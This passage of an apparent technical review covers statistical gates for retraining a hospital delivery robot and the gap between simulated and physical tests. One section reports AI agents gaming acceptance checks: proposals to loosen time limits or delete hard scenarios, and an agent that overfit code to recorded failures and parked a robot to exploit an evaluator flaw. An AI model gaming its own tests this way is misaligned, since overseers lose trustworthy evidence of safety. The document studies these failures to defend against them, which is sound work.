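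Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem. One type works like a series of bets against the claim that the candidate is unsafe. Suppose the hospital wants evidence that the violation rate is below 1.5% and expects a good candidate to have a rate of 0.1%. It starts with one imaginary euro. Each clean trial multiplies the money by 0.999/0.985, or about 1.014, and each violation multiplies it by 0.001/0.015, or one fifteenth. If the true rate is exactly 1.5%, the average multiplier is

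$$0.985\times\frac{0.999}{0.985} + 0.015\times\frac{0.001}{0.015} = 1$$

The bet is then fair, and if the true rate is higher, the hospital loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, a player who starts with one euro and makes only fair or unfavorable bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros. The hospital can therefore pass the candidate as soon as it has 20 euros, however often it checks.

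A candidate with no violations reaches the target after 213 trials, compared with 199 for a test of fixed length. One violation means it needs about 192 more clean trials, but the team may continue testing, which a fixed-length test doesn't allow. The method also works with the error budget, under which the target at the twentieth update is 8,400 euros and takes about 640 clean trials to reach.

In Yu's simulations, two anytime-valid tests falsely indicated an improvement in 0.3% and 0.7% of comparisons. When one policy was eight percentage points better, they detected the difference 61% and 86% of the time, after an average of 920 and 700 episodes. These results depend on running both policies from the same starting states, so that any random influence on a trial affects both. When Yu simulated influences that affected only one policy, the tests that counted episode by episode falsely indicated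 an improvement between 11.8% and 50.5% of the time.

With these tests, the team can stop whenever it likes while testing one candidate. The tests give no protection if the candidate has already trained on the trials, because the bets are then no longer fair.

### When training adapts to the batch

Suppose the team saves work by running the same 200 scenarios, with the same random values, at every update. Successive versions of a policy often share faults. If twenty candidates all fail in the same 1.5% of situations and the batch includes none of those situations, all twenty will pass. The chance of drawing such a batch is 4.9%, so the team is less likely to get any false passes than if it drew a fresh batch for each candidate. But if it does draw such a batch, repeating the test will never reveal the fault, while a fresh batch would probably reveal it at the next update.

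The problem gets worse when the team trains on the batch's failures. Say a candidate hits a wheelchair user in three of the 200 trials, each at a different corridor crossing. The team adds those three trials to the training data, and the next candidate stops correctly at all three crossings. It passes all 200 trials, yet it may still hit wheelchair users at all other crossings. The usual bound of 1.49% no longer applies, because the test now includes trials from the candidate's training data.

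*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which this happened. A language-model agent spent 123 rounds rewriting the skills of a simulated kitchen robot, which had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. To pass, a change had to fix a recorded failure and then do well on fresh scenes. Changes kept passing, but the robot never completed the task.

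The tests were part of the reason. When the robot already had a perfect score on the fresh scenes, the rules didn't require a change to improve it, and about two dozen changes passed only by fixing failures the agent had already seen. To find the top shelf, the agent wrote about 3,000 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds, largely to fit two recorded situations. All 27 of its attempts fixed the same situation and failed to fix the other. One version passed every test in round 36, but the problem returned when the robot began viewing the fridge from other positions.

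Better tests alone would probably not have made the project succeed. The robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was on top, and the robot rarely got far enough to practise the later steps. The experiment was also a single run with no comparison group, and the agent changed code, not a policy's weights. Still, retraining on the failures from a small batch could have a similar effect. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites the experiment when it asks anyone claiming an improvement to show gains on held-out tasks and no losses on earlier ones.

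Even if no policy has trained on the batch, picking the one with the highest score tends to overstate how good that policy is. In one of Yu's experiments, a retrained policy succeeded in 63% of 100 episodes and became the version that later ones had to beat. Over 1,200 episodes, the same policy scored 56.5%. Yu calculates that picking the best of 27 scores, each from 100 episodes, overstates the policy's success rate by 9.8 percentage points on average.

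### Holdouts and limited feedback

The team can prevent this by keeping some scenarios out of training and earlier decisions. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Cynthia Dwork and others on reusing holdouts, and conclude that anyone who reuses test feedback needs either fresh evidence or a statistical correction. Keeping the scenarios secret isn't enough, because the results still influence which candidates come next.

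How much earlier results influence a later retraining depends on what the team learns from them. Suppose the holdout is a random sample, and the team learns only whether each candidate passed. Until the first pass, every answer is "fail", so the team could have planned the whole series of candidates in advance. About 400 trials are then enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% over twenty attempts, provided the team replaces the holdout after the first pass.

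If the team keeps the same holdout after a pass, each result, pass or fail, can lead to a different retraining. Over twenty updates, that makes about a million possible candidates, and the team needs about 1,100 trials to guard against all of them. If each failure report also includes the first scenario the candidate failed, there are far more possible candidates, and guarding against all of them takes about 12,000 trials. Running fresh trials at every update under the shared error budget takes about 9,800 in total.

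These figures are for the worst case, and real retraining is unlikely to exploit every answer so efficiently. They still show why a secret holdout should return as little information as possible. Because "fail" doesn't tell engineers what to fix, they can look for the fault in a separate development set, or examine the failed scenario and then remove it from the holdout.

Reusing a holdout saves scenarios but not computing time, because every candidate still has to run through all of them. When a program can generate new trials, using fresh ones is simpler. A reusable holdout makes more sense for scenarios that take a lot of work to build, such as randomly chosen encounters from the hospital's logs that staff have to reconstruct by hand.

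### A gate for unattended retraining

Yu built AgenticRobotics, a system in which a language model manages the training, testing and adoption of robot policies without a person in the loop. Its promotion rule compares the new version's success rate with the best so far. If version *i* succeeds in *s*<sub>i</sub> of *n*<sub>i</sub> episodes, the rule calculates a margin *w* for chance:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{s_i+1}{n_i+2}, \qquad w = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_1(1-\tilde p_1)}{n_1+2}+\frac{\tilde p_2(1-\tilde p_2)}{n_2+2}}$$

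The system adopts the new version outright if it is better by at least 1.5*w*. With 100 episodes per version and success rates near 56%, this threshold is about 20 points. An operator can replace *w* with a fixed minimum gain, and a minimum of 8 points sets the threshold at 12. An improvement below the threshold leads to a second test, which runs both versions on the same episodes. If there is no improvement, the system keeps the old version and, after repeated failures, has to try a different kind of change.

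A policy's recorded quality expires when the policy is retrained, so the system won't use the new version unattended until its quality has been measured. The system ranks policies by a lower confidence limit, so a policy with two successes in two attempts (a limit of 34%) ranks below one with 46 in 100 (37%). Yu has tested the software for this, but no real run has triggered the expiry rule yet.

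Yu used 1,600 simulated episodes to measure eight saved versions from one training run and test how well the gates select among them. Yu used five tasks for selection and held out five others for the final comparison.

| Method | Success on held-out tasks | False promotions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last version | 60.0% | not applicable |
| Random search | 54.4% | not applicable |
| Anytime-valid gate | 53.9% | 0.067 |
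| 8-point rule | 51.8% | 0.005 |
| 12-point rule | 50.0% | 0.001 |

The 12-point rule made 0.001 false promotions per run, compared with 0.005 to 0.021 for the earlier 8-point rule. But every method that used measurements chose a policy that did 5.6 to 10.0 points worse on the held-out tasks than the last version. Different versions did best on the selection tasks and the held-out tasks, so a good score on one set did not reliably predict a good score on the other. The strictest gate fell furthest behind because it also rejected real improvements.

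The last version in Yu's training run was also the best, which favors always taking the latest, so this result may not justify having no gate at all. Yu expects the comparison to reverse when a policy gets worse late in training. In the ROBO-COP experiments, adopting every retrained policy was barely better than never retraining. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* also cites a study in which accepting every revision made a robot's supporting software worse, while testing each revision against the current version improved results on held-out tasks.

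Yu measured only task success in simulation, not whether the robot behaved ethically. A hospital might accept a policy that completes fewer deliveries if the gate reliably rejects policies that hurt patients, but this experiment can't show whether the gate would reject them.

### Who may change the acceptance criteria?

Although a robot's policy normally can't edit the test it has to pass, an automated retraining program might be able to, especially if it is a language-model agent that writes code. The easiest way to get a candidate through could be to raise the time limit for stopping from 1 second to 1.5, delete a difficult scenario as unrealistic, or leave out the occasions when staff had to step in.

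Zhou and colleagues let a self-improving robot revise its own checks, but not use those checks to approve the revision, because a checker that approves its own changes could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting any better. They therefore want an independent evaluator whose tasks and scoring rule the retraining program can't read, train on or modify. To compare an old checker with a new one, the evaluator scores the robots that each one approves. Accepting more updates is not evidence that the new checker is better. Zhou and colleagues also warn that an agent may mistake text in a log for an instruction, and they say no such text should be able to change the safety requirements or disable a stop mechanism.

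Yu tested a program that recalculated each score from the individual episodes and added a cryptographic signature linking the score to the policy version. The program detected all six kinds of tampering that Yu tried, while the system's ordinary method detected none. The locked holdout also blocked three simulated attempts to read it early.

But an agent can exploit a mistake in the criteria without changing them. In Wang's experiment, only humans could edit the evaluator, which treated a target as reachable if it lay within a certain distance of the base of the robot's arm. The agent learned to park the robot at that distance, to within a millimetre in hundreds of cases, and the arm then couldn't reach the object. Over the whole experiment, people made 113 repairs to the testing software and its instructions, about two for each of the agent's accepted changes.

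The agent was the first to diagnose several of these errors, often while explaining why it wouldn't change a skill. A retraining program should therefore be able to report a suspected fault in the gate, and someone outside the retraining team should decide what to do about it. Wang suggests testing any proposed change to the evaluator by replaying old records to see which decisions would change. If the hospital's incumbent would have failed under a corrected rule, the hospital needs to look at the robot now on its wards before it considers another candidate.

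### A fixed batch or a new one?

A fixed batch makes it easy to compare this month's candidate with last month's, and an auditor can run it again years later. It also catches old faults that return, which is a danger when retraining one behaviour can erase another. But a fixed batch may stop providing new information. Wang's system reused four random seeds per task, and the fridge and cabinet runs were identical for more than a dozen rounds.

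New scenarios solve this problem but make it harder to compare policies. If the candidate commits two violations this month and its predecessor committed one last month, the new batch may have been more difficult. Running the predecessor through the same new scenarios gives a fair comparison. Zhou and colleagues suggest either retesting earlier versions whenever the test set grows or comparing all versions on an anchor subset that never changes.

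Comparing each candidate only with its predecessor can also hide a slow decline in safety. If the hospital tolerates an increase of half a percentage point at every update, the violation rate could rise from 1% to 11% over twenty updates. An absolute ceiling on the rate prevents this, as does comparing each candidate with the original policy as well.

The team can keep a renewed batch open to audit by publishing the scenario generator and its probabilities in advance, drawing the random values only after freezing the candidate policy, and keeping those values on file. The generator also needs occasional renewal. If its simulated patients always slow down before they step into a corridor, a policy can learn to rely on that, and millions of new trials from the same generator won't reveal the mistake.

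The hospital can use both a fixed set of past failures and written-rule cases, and fresh random trials to bound the violation rate. At the speed of Kim's robot-arm simulations, the 600 fresh trials for the twentieth update would take less than 20 minutes. Whenever a candidate fails a fresh scenario, the team can add it to the fixed set for later updates. The team should run each fixed scenario several times, because results can vary even under identical settings. When Yu repeated 100 episodes with the same policy and seeds, 22 of them ended differently.

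## How well does simulation predict what the physical robot will do?

Every violation rate in the hospital's calculations so far is a rate inside the simulator. The physical robot may behave differently, which engineers call the sim-to-real gap. The size of the gap depends on what is being measured. A simulator may predict fairly well which of two policies will complete more deliveries and still be badly wrong about how often either one bumps into people.

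### Sensing, contact and timing

Visual differences between simulation and reality can matter even when people barely notice them. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested robot-arm policies in simulated copies of real scenes. They kept the real arm's motion but gave the policies simulated images, and concluded that the images were the main source of error. They suspect the cause is details such as slightly different lighting and missing shadows between objects.

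A robot's estimate of its own position can also drift. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a robot succeeded in 77.1% of simulated episodes but only 61.1% of real ones. The paper attributes the gap mainly to drift in the tracking system and imprecise motion. But the robot ran only 18 real episodes. It succeeded in 11, and the simulated rate would predict about 14, so chance could explain much of the difference.

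Contact is difficult to simulate because a small error in shape or friction can change the rest of the simulation. Even collision detection can be unreliable. *VLPSA* (2026), a study of a safety filter for robot arms, found that the physics simulator MuJoCo logged collisions in which the objects' visible surfaces never overlapped. Closer inspection confirmed 89% of the collisions logged without a filter, but only 41% of those logged with the new filter. An oracle based on the log would therefore have understated the filter's benefit. In a few other cases, an obstacle moved although the simulator had logged no contact.

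Timing errors arise because many simulators pause the simulated world while the policy computes its next action, whereas patients on a real ward keep moving. If the robot moves at 1.2 metres per second and takes 0.15 seconds longer to react than it did in simulation, it travels another 18 centimetres, which may be enough to hit someone. Retraining can increase the delay if the new policy uses a larger network that takes longer to run. The team should measure the delay on the robot's own computer and include it in the simulation.

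### Simulated people

The simplest way to simulate a patient is to script their movements, such as "walk out of the side room at 0.8 metres per second". The team can also replay the movements of real people from the robot's logs. In both cases the simulated person moves the same way whatever the robot does, whereas a real patient might stop, step back or grab the robot for support.

Because people replayed from logs don't react to the robot, a test can be too harsh. The robot gets the blame for a collision that almost anyone would avoid by taking half a step back. The test can also be too easy. Suppose the logs show a nurse crossing in front of the incumbent, which always hesitates at crossings. In the replay, the faster candidate reaches the crossing before her and drives through without a violation. The real nurse, who is used to a robot that waits, might see the candidate coming and step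 out anyway.

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, measured how much difference it makes when simulated people react to a robot. They studied household robots that move objects to where they expect the user to want them. Earlier researchers had scored such robots offline, by comparing each action with a fixed record of what a person did alone. Patel and Chernova instead ran a closed-loop evaluation, in which the robot's actions change the home and the simulated person has to deal with the result. Their scripted user followed the recorded routine, but skipped any task the robot had already done and fetched objects from wherever the robot had left them. Their adapting user was a language model that could accept the robot's action, undo it or move the object somewhere else.

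They tested two existing methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, and retrained both every five days on everything that had happened so far, including the effects of the robot's own actions. The scores are F1 values, which here rise when the robot saves the user work and fall when it takes unwanted actions or misses opportunities.

| Method | Offline | Scripted user | Adapting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 |
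| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 |

Patel and Chernova give two reasons why offline scores are too high. First, when the robot makes a mistake, such as putting a bowl in the wrong place, it creates a situation that isn't in the record, where it is more likely to make another. Second, when the robot helps, the user has time for something else, so the record no longer predicts what the user will want next. The simulated users' goals hardly changed in this experiment, so the drop in scores probably comes mostly from the robot's repeated mistakes. With STREAK, the adapting user had to undo so many actions that the robot created far more work than it saved.

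The choice of simulated person also changed the ranking. STREAK did better than SLaTe-PRO offline and with the scripted user, but much worse with the adapting one. A gate could therefore pass either method and reject the other, depending on which simulated people it used. These scores don't show how a real household would fare, because nobody compared the language model with real users in this setting. The experiment also measured helpfulness, not safety, but a delivery robot faces the same two problems whenever people change their behaviour in response to it.

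Retraining only on the robot's better actions may not help. When Patel and Chernova discarded the actions that users had rejected, the share of work saved fell by 14.3 percentage points with the scripted user. They think the filtering moved the training data further from the situations the robot would face. The hospital could make the same mistake by retraining only on deliveries that went smoothly.

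People also adapt to the robot over weeks, which a half-minute trial can't show. Staff who learn that it always stops may start crossing in front of it without looking, and a patient it once startled may stop using the corridor. The hospital can prepare for some of this by running the same scenarios with several kinds of simulated people, including careless, frightened and overly cooperative ones, and requiring the candidate to pass with all of them. It should also compare the simulated people's reactions with those of volunteers who meet the physical robot, because the team may otherwise simulate people who behave as its own engineers would.

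### From a virtual farm to a physical rover

Even a crude simulator can be useful, as an early comparison shows. *Testing an agriculture robot in virtual crop fields* (Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues, 2019) compared simulated tests of Oz, a weeding robot made by the French company Naïo Technologies, with the company's own field tests. *The virtual lands of Oz* (2020) describes the same project. Naïo recorded 23 navigation failures in five half-day sessions. The researchers, who didn't know which faults the company had found, generated 80 random missions in virtual fields and ran each five times. Almost half of the 400 runs failed.

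The problems found in simulation had caused 20 of the 23 field failures (87%). This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a single problem accounted for 65% of the field failures, and a fault that common is hard to miss. Naïo had to redevelop Oz's U-turns from scratch. The simulation also showed that the robot needed more room to turn than its conditions of use allowed, which nobody had noticed in the field.

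The simulation missed one problem because its images were too clear, and another because it modelled skidding and slipping wheels badly. It also produced failures that would not have happened on a farm. For example, Oz appeared to exceed its speed limit because the simulator ignored engine braking.

Engineers at the robot maker ANYbotics were similarly positive in a more recent trial of automatically generated navigation tests. According to *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), participants said the simulated failures matched ones they had seen on real robots, and they had little or no concern about the sim-to-real gap. But engineers can only recognise failures they have already seen, and their answers don't show how many real failures the simulator would miss.

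A rover controlled by a neural network provides a less comforting result. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for image changes that make the rover drive out of bounds. The researchers chose 60 of these changes, half of which had caused a failure in simulation, and tried each once on the physical rover. They compared every physical run with two simulated runs, which gave 120 comparisons:

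| | Physical rover failed | Physical rover stayed on course |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover failed | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on course | 28 | 31 |

Of the 59 tests passed in simulation, 28 (47%) failed on the physical rover. The rate would be much lower in ordinary driving, because the search had selected image changes that cause trouble. Each physical run was also used in two comparisons, so the 120 comparisons contain less information than 120 separate tests would. Even so, the simulator missed about a third of the physical failures under conditions chosen to expose them.

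### When the simulator is at fault

A simulator error can also make a policy fail a test when it did nothing wrong. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, describe an episode in which a robot arm puts a can in a basket and lets go. Within a single 4-millisecond simulation step, the can accelerates from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot isn't touching it, and flies out of the basket, so the benchmark records a failure.

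The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX, a widely used physics engine. PhysX calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about 2 centimetres, even though the two weren't touching. It then removed the imaginary overlap in one step, which launched the can.

To find such cases, Zhou, Wu and colleagues built an auditing tool called SimuGuard. It records every simulation step and flags any object that starts moving at a contact faster than gravity or the robot's push can explain. It then replays the episode with the same robot commands but limits how fast the engine may push overlapping objects apart, starting a tenth of a second before the suspicious contact. Nothing else differs, so the limit must be responsible for any change in the outcome. When the researchers applied the same limit to 133 episodes with no suspicious contact, no outcome changed.

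In an audit of 50 tasks, a policy called LingBot-VA failed 44 times on the five tasks that involved thin-walled containers, and 40 of those failures contained a contact artefact of this kind. In the replays, 21 of the 40 became successes, so the simulator caused about half of the 44 failures. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures contained an artefact. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations had the same problem. On one task, 16 of their 22 failures involved an ejected can.

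Artefacts also caused false passes. They occurred in 19 of LingBot-VA's successes, and in some of these a can flew out of the basket and happened to land back in it. Ten of the 19 became failures on replay. The policy's overall success rate on the five tasks rose only from 83.1% to 87.3%, but 31 individual verdicts changed. A team that investigates only failed trials will remove false failures but keep false passes, which biases the gate towards the candidate.

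Repairing the engine worked better than correcting the scores. With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the container tasks, compared with 89 before, and no artefacts occurred. Its success rate on 39 other tasks barely changed. Artefacts had less effect on four other benchmarks, where removing them usually changed success rates by a percentage point or less. People still need to check the flags, because on two of those benchmarks fewer than a third of the checked flags marked real artefacts.

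### Do simulated and real success rates agree?

Researchers often validate a simulator by running several policies both in simulation and on a physical robot, then calculating the Pearson correlation *r* between the two sets of success rates. If each policy's real success rate is plotted against its simulated one, *r* is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation.

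In recent studies, simulation has often predicted real performance well. Jain and colleagues built simulated scenes from short videos of six real ones and found an average correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results, with 0.81 in the worst scene. *H2RBench* (2026), which compares ways of teaching robots from human demonstrations, reports correlations of 0.971 for training on robot data alone and 0.894 with the most human data added. In *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), an evaluator who had not seen the simulated results tested four versions of a grasping policy on a real robot. Results from the 250 real runs were similar to those from 5,000 simulated episodes, although four versions are too few to establish much.

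Older benchmarks can be much worse predictors. When Jain and colleagues tested their policies on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, nearly all scored between 90 and 95%, although their performance on physical robots ranged from poor to good. The hospital couldn't use such a benchmark to tell whether its candidate is better than the incumbent.

The good results in *PolaRiS* also depend on training each policy further on about 350 simulated demonstrations before testing. Without this step, the simulation did not rank the policies accurately. But the extra training changes the weights, so a gate that used it would not be testing the candidate itself. The hospital could include the same step in every retraining and deploy the resulting weights, but it would then have to check that the simulated data hadn't made the real robot worse.

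### Learned video simulators

A newer kind of simulator replaces explicit physics with a video model that generates what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's Veo video generator for a two-armed robot and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions. The model ranked the policies well, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones.

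The model's main advantage is that testers can change a scene by editing a picture. The researchers added unfamiliar objects, distracting toys and coloured backgrounds, then rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. The model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would lower the robot's success rate the most, and its predicted success rates across the types of change correlated with the real ones at 0.86.

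Video models can also invent things. Choromanski and colleagues show an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles something else, and their episodes last only 8 seconds. Jain and colleagues got much worse results from an openly available video model, Ctrl-World. They measured its ranking errors by the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,|R_i-R_j|\,e_{ij}$$

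Here *R*<sub>i</sub> is the real score of policy *i*, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The formula averages the worst ranking mistake involving each policy. Ctrl-World had a value of 0.22, so on average the worst mistake involved two policies whose real scores differed by 22 points on a 100-point scale.

### What happened in safety tests

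Choromanski and colleagues also used their video model to look for dangerous behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand while reaching for the block. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors inside. The researchers staged these scenes with physical props and saw the same behaviour, so the model can reveal real dangers. To learn how many dangers the model fails to reveal, they would also have had to stage scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely.

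In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared violation rates directly. They ran three robot-arm policies in twelve matched conditions, 30 times each in simulation and 30 times on a physical arm. Simulated and physical results had a correlation of 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success (finishing the task without a violation), but 0.09 for the violation rate. When one policy committed more violations than another in simulation, it also did so on the physical arm in only two of six cases. The same kinds of unsafe behaviour did occur in both settings, such as one policy knocking an object over before opening a drawer.

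The study covered only twelve conditions, so its data are compatible with a true correlation for violations anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6. The physical scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones. Human operators judged the physical runs while a program judged the simulated ones, so some of the disagreement may come from the judging. But both problems also affected the figures for task success, which agreed well. The high correlation for safe success is less reassuring than it looks, because a policy that rarely finishes its task will have a low rate of safe success both in simulation and on the physical robot.

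### Why correlation can't validate a safety gate

A robot's average success rate can stay the same while its safety changes substantially. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, the physical robot succeeded in 61.1% of episodes both with and without its safety filter, but it collided in 27.8% of episodes without the filter and in none with it. The hospital could not have seen this difference from the success rates alone, even if a simulator had predicted both perfectly.

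A high correlation also doesn't show that simulated and real violation rates are close. If the simulated rates were always a tenth of the real ones, the correlation would be 1, and the gate would pass robots with ten times the violation rate measured in simulation. The hospital needs to know how often the physical robot commits a violation in a trial that it passed in simulation.

Suppose the hospital runs 200 paired trials, in which the robot faces the same scenario once in simulation and once in a mock-up of the ward:

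| | Physical violation | No physical violation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in simulation | 6 | 184 |
| Violation in simulation | 7 | 3 |

Simulation and the physical robot gave the same result in 191 of the 200 trials (95.5%), and their overall violation rates were similar, at 5% and 6.5%. But 6 of the 13 violations on the physical robot had passed in simulation, which is 3.2% of the 190 simulated passes. If the same share held on the wards, a robot that would pass all of its 50 sensitive situations a day in simulation would still commit about 1.6 violations a day.

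This share depends on how often the robot commits violations as well as on the quality of the simulator. Let *v* be the real violation rate, *m* the proportion of real violations that the simulator passes, and *f* the proportion of harmless trials that it wrongly fails. The share of simulated passes that are real violations is then

$$\frac{vm}{vm+(1-v)(1-f)}$$

For the rover, *m* was 33% and *f* was 9%. If these error rates also held for a robot that commits a violation in 1% of trials, about 0.4% of the trials that passed in simulation would be violations on the physical robot, compared with 47% for the rover. About 7% of the trials that failed in simulation would be real violations, compared with 95% for the rover. Even a robot that never commits a violation would fail about 9% of its simulated trials, so it would almost certainly fail the hospital's gate.

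The hospital can't assume that the simulator's error rates will stay the same after retraining. If the simulated floor has too much grip, a candidate trained on it may learn to brake late. It would then do well in simulation and badly on the wards, even if the incumbent behaved the same in both. The hospital therefore needs some paired trials with each new candidate. Statistical methods can combine these with the much larger number of simulated trials.

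### The case for simulation

Some tests, such as having a frail hospital patient step in front of a moving robot 200 times, are too dangerous to run except in simulation. A dummy can replace the patient in a few physical trials, but it won't flinch or grab the robot.

Simulation also makes it easier to compare the two policies on identical trials and to find the cause of a failure. Repeating a trial exactly takes some work, but Zhou, Wu and colleagues reproduced every step of their recorded episodes. The engineers at ANYbotics especially valued that they could turn one known failure on a real robot into a set of simulated tests.

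Many faults don't depend on precise physics. Waeselynck and colleagues concluded that a simulator with low physical fidelity can reveal many navigation bugs. In the hospital, floor friction has little effect on whether the robot chooses the ward with the more urgent need, or on whether it takes a shortcut through an isolation area, provided it can read the sign. Simulation is therefore likely to be more reliable for resource allocation and regulatory boundaries than for encounters with people, where braking, timing and human reactions matter. The hospital should use most of its limited physical trials on those encounters.

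## Can simulated and real trials be combined into a bound on real violations?

The hospital can turn a simulated violation rate into a bound on the real one if it knows how far apart the two can be. The simplest method adds that distance to the simulated rate:

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + d$$

Here *d* is the total variation distance between simulated and real outcomes, which is the largest gap, over all possible events, between an event's probability in simulation and its probability in reality. A violation is one such event, so its real rate can exceed its simulated rate by at most *d*. If 200 clean trials bound the simulated rate at 1.49% and *d* is 5%, the real rate is at most 6.49%. More simulated trials would reduce the 1.49% but not the 5%. At 50 sensitive situations a day, the 5% alone allows two or three violations a day.

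### Where the distance comes from

Testers have to assume this distance or measure it with the physical robot, because they can't learn it from simulation alone. The simulated trials would come out the same whether the hospital's floors were dry or freshly polished, but the real violation rate might be very different.

The distance also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the only outcomes are "violation" and "no violation", *d* is the difference between the two violation rates, so a team that assumes *d* is 5% is assuming most of what it wants to find out about the real rate. If the outcome is everything that happens in a trial, small differences add up. For example, if simulation and reality differ by 0.1% in what happens at each step, and the policy takes ten steps a second, the distance could reach 63% in a 100-second trial.

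Vincent and colleagues use a one-sided distance that counts only shifts towards worse outcomes. For violations, they assume that the real rate exceeds the simulated rate by at most α. They first calculate how much confidence an ordinary bound loses under such a shift. Suppose the hospital's candidate has a true violation rate of 0.5% in simulation and 1.5% on the wards. It has a 37% chance of completing 200 simulated trials without a violation, and the team would then report a bound of 1.49%, below the real rate. The gap of one percentage point therefore reduces the confidence from 95% to 63%.

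They restore the 95% confidence by adding α to the ordinary bound, which gives the same 6.49% as before. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot by making its starting position more or less variable than in the trials used to compute the bound. The adjusted bounds kept their confidence level whenever the shift was no larger than α. But the researchers could measure the shift because the "real" robot in these tests was also simulated. They admit that choosing α in practice "may be challenging".

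### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Paired trials let the team measure the difference instead of assuming it. The team averages the simulated results, then adds the average difference between the real and simulated results in the pairs:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

Each *f* is 1 if a simulated trial contained a violation and 0 if it didn't, and each *y* is the same for a physical trial. There are *N* simulated trials and *n* pairs. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference and the second term the rectifier.

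Suppose the candidate commits violations in 1% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, the physical robot commits two violations that the simulator missed, and all the other results agree. The average difference is 2 percentage points, so the estimated real rate is 3%. Its standard error, which measures the likely size of the chance error, is about 1.4 points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times 0.98}{100}} = 0.014$$

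Nearly all of this error comes from the 100 pairs, since the 10,000 simulated trials have a standard error of only 0.1 points. Running a million simulated trials would still leave an error of 1.4 points.

The usual normal approximation gives an upper bound of 5.3% (3 plus 1.645 standard errors), but it is unreliable with so few violations. A safer method adds exact upper bounds on the rate of missed violations and the simulated rate. Dividing the 5% error rate between these two bounds gives a total of about 7.6%. The approximation is even worse if all 100 pairs agree, because the rectifier's estimated standard error is then zero, although the simulator could still be missing violations in almost 3% of trials.

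In this example, the team would have gotten a tighter bound by ignoring the simulator. Two violations in 100 physical trials give an exact bound of 6.2%. The simulator didn't help because neither violation appeared in simulation. In general, the correction improves on physical trials alone only if the difference *y* − *f* has a lower variance than *y*. When the simulated and physical results have equal variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

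This condition holds for the 200 invented pairs used earlier to compare the simulator with a mock-up of the ward. Simulation caught 7 of the 13 physical violations, and the correlation was 0.59. Combined with thousands of additional simulated trials, those 200 pairs would be about as informative as 271 physical trials alone, so the same information would take 26% fewer physical trials.

### How much did pairing save on a real robot?

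Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, found savings of about this size. Their version of the correction, SureSim, replaces the normal approximation with confidence intervals that are valid for small samples. They first tested how well an arm policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate handled about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping the object.

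They used 60 paired trials and up to 700 additional simulations. Each pair compared an object's average score in five physical runs with its average in 100 simulated runs, so the 60 pairs took 300 physical runs. The physical and simulated averages had a correlation of 0.72. Adding the simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. With them, the team would have needed over 25% fewer physical trials than with physical testing alone.

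With a more general policy called π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was still over 20%. The benefit levelled off after about 500 additional simulations. But when Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved nothing. The policy did well from the other three positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences between results. A robot that rarely commits violations poses a similar problem, because almost all its physical results are the same.

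The method assumes that the pairs are a random sample of the same situations as the additional simulations. The experiments met this condition only roughly, because the additional objects came from a different collection that the researchers had filtered for similar shapes and categories. The hospital could meet it exactly by drawing 10,000 scenarios from one generator and physically staging a random 100 of them, including any that were hard to stage.

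A related method, the control variate, gives simulated results less weight when they predict the physical ones poorly. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied it to logs from a self-driving car, paired with simulations that reconstructed the same drives. There, 138 paired samples were as informative as 807 real ones about the closest distance to an obstacle at intersections. That is a much larger reduction in real samples than SureSim's, but the simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995. The method also has to estimate its uncertainty from the pairs. When Badithela and colleagues tested it with one simulator standing in for the real world, its intervals could miss the true value more often as they added simulations.

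### Letting simulators place the bets

Another approach uses simulators only to decide how to bet on physical trials. It builds on the tests in which an imaginary euro grows to 20 if the evidence is strong enough. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) used such bets to improve estimates of a robot's performance but gave no bound. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extended the idea to confidence intervals, which it calls certificates.

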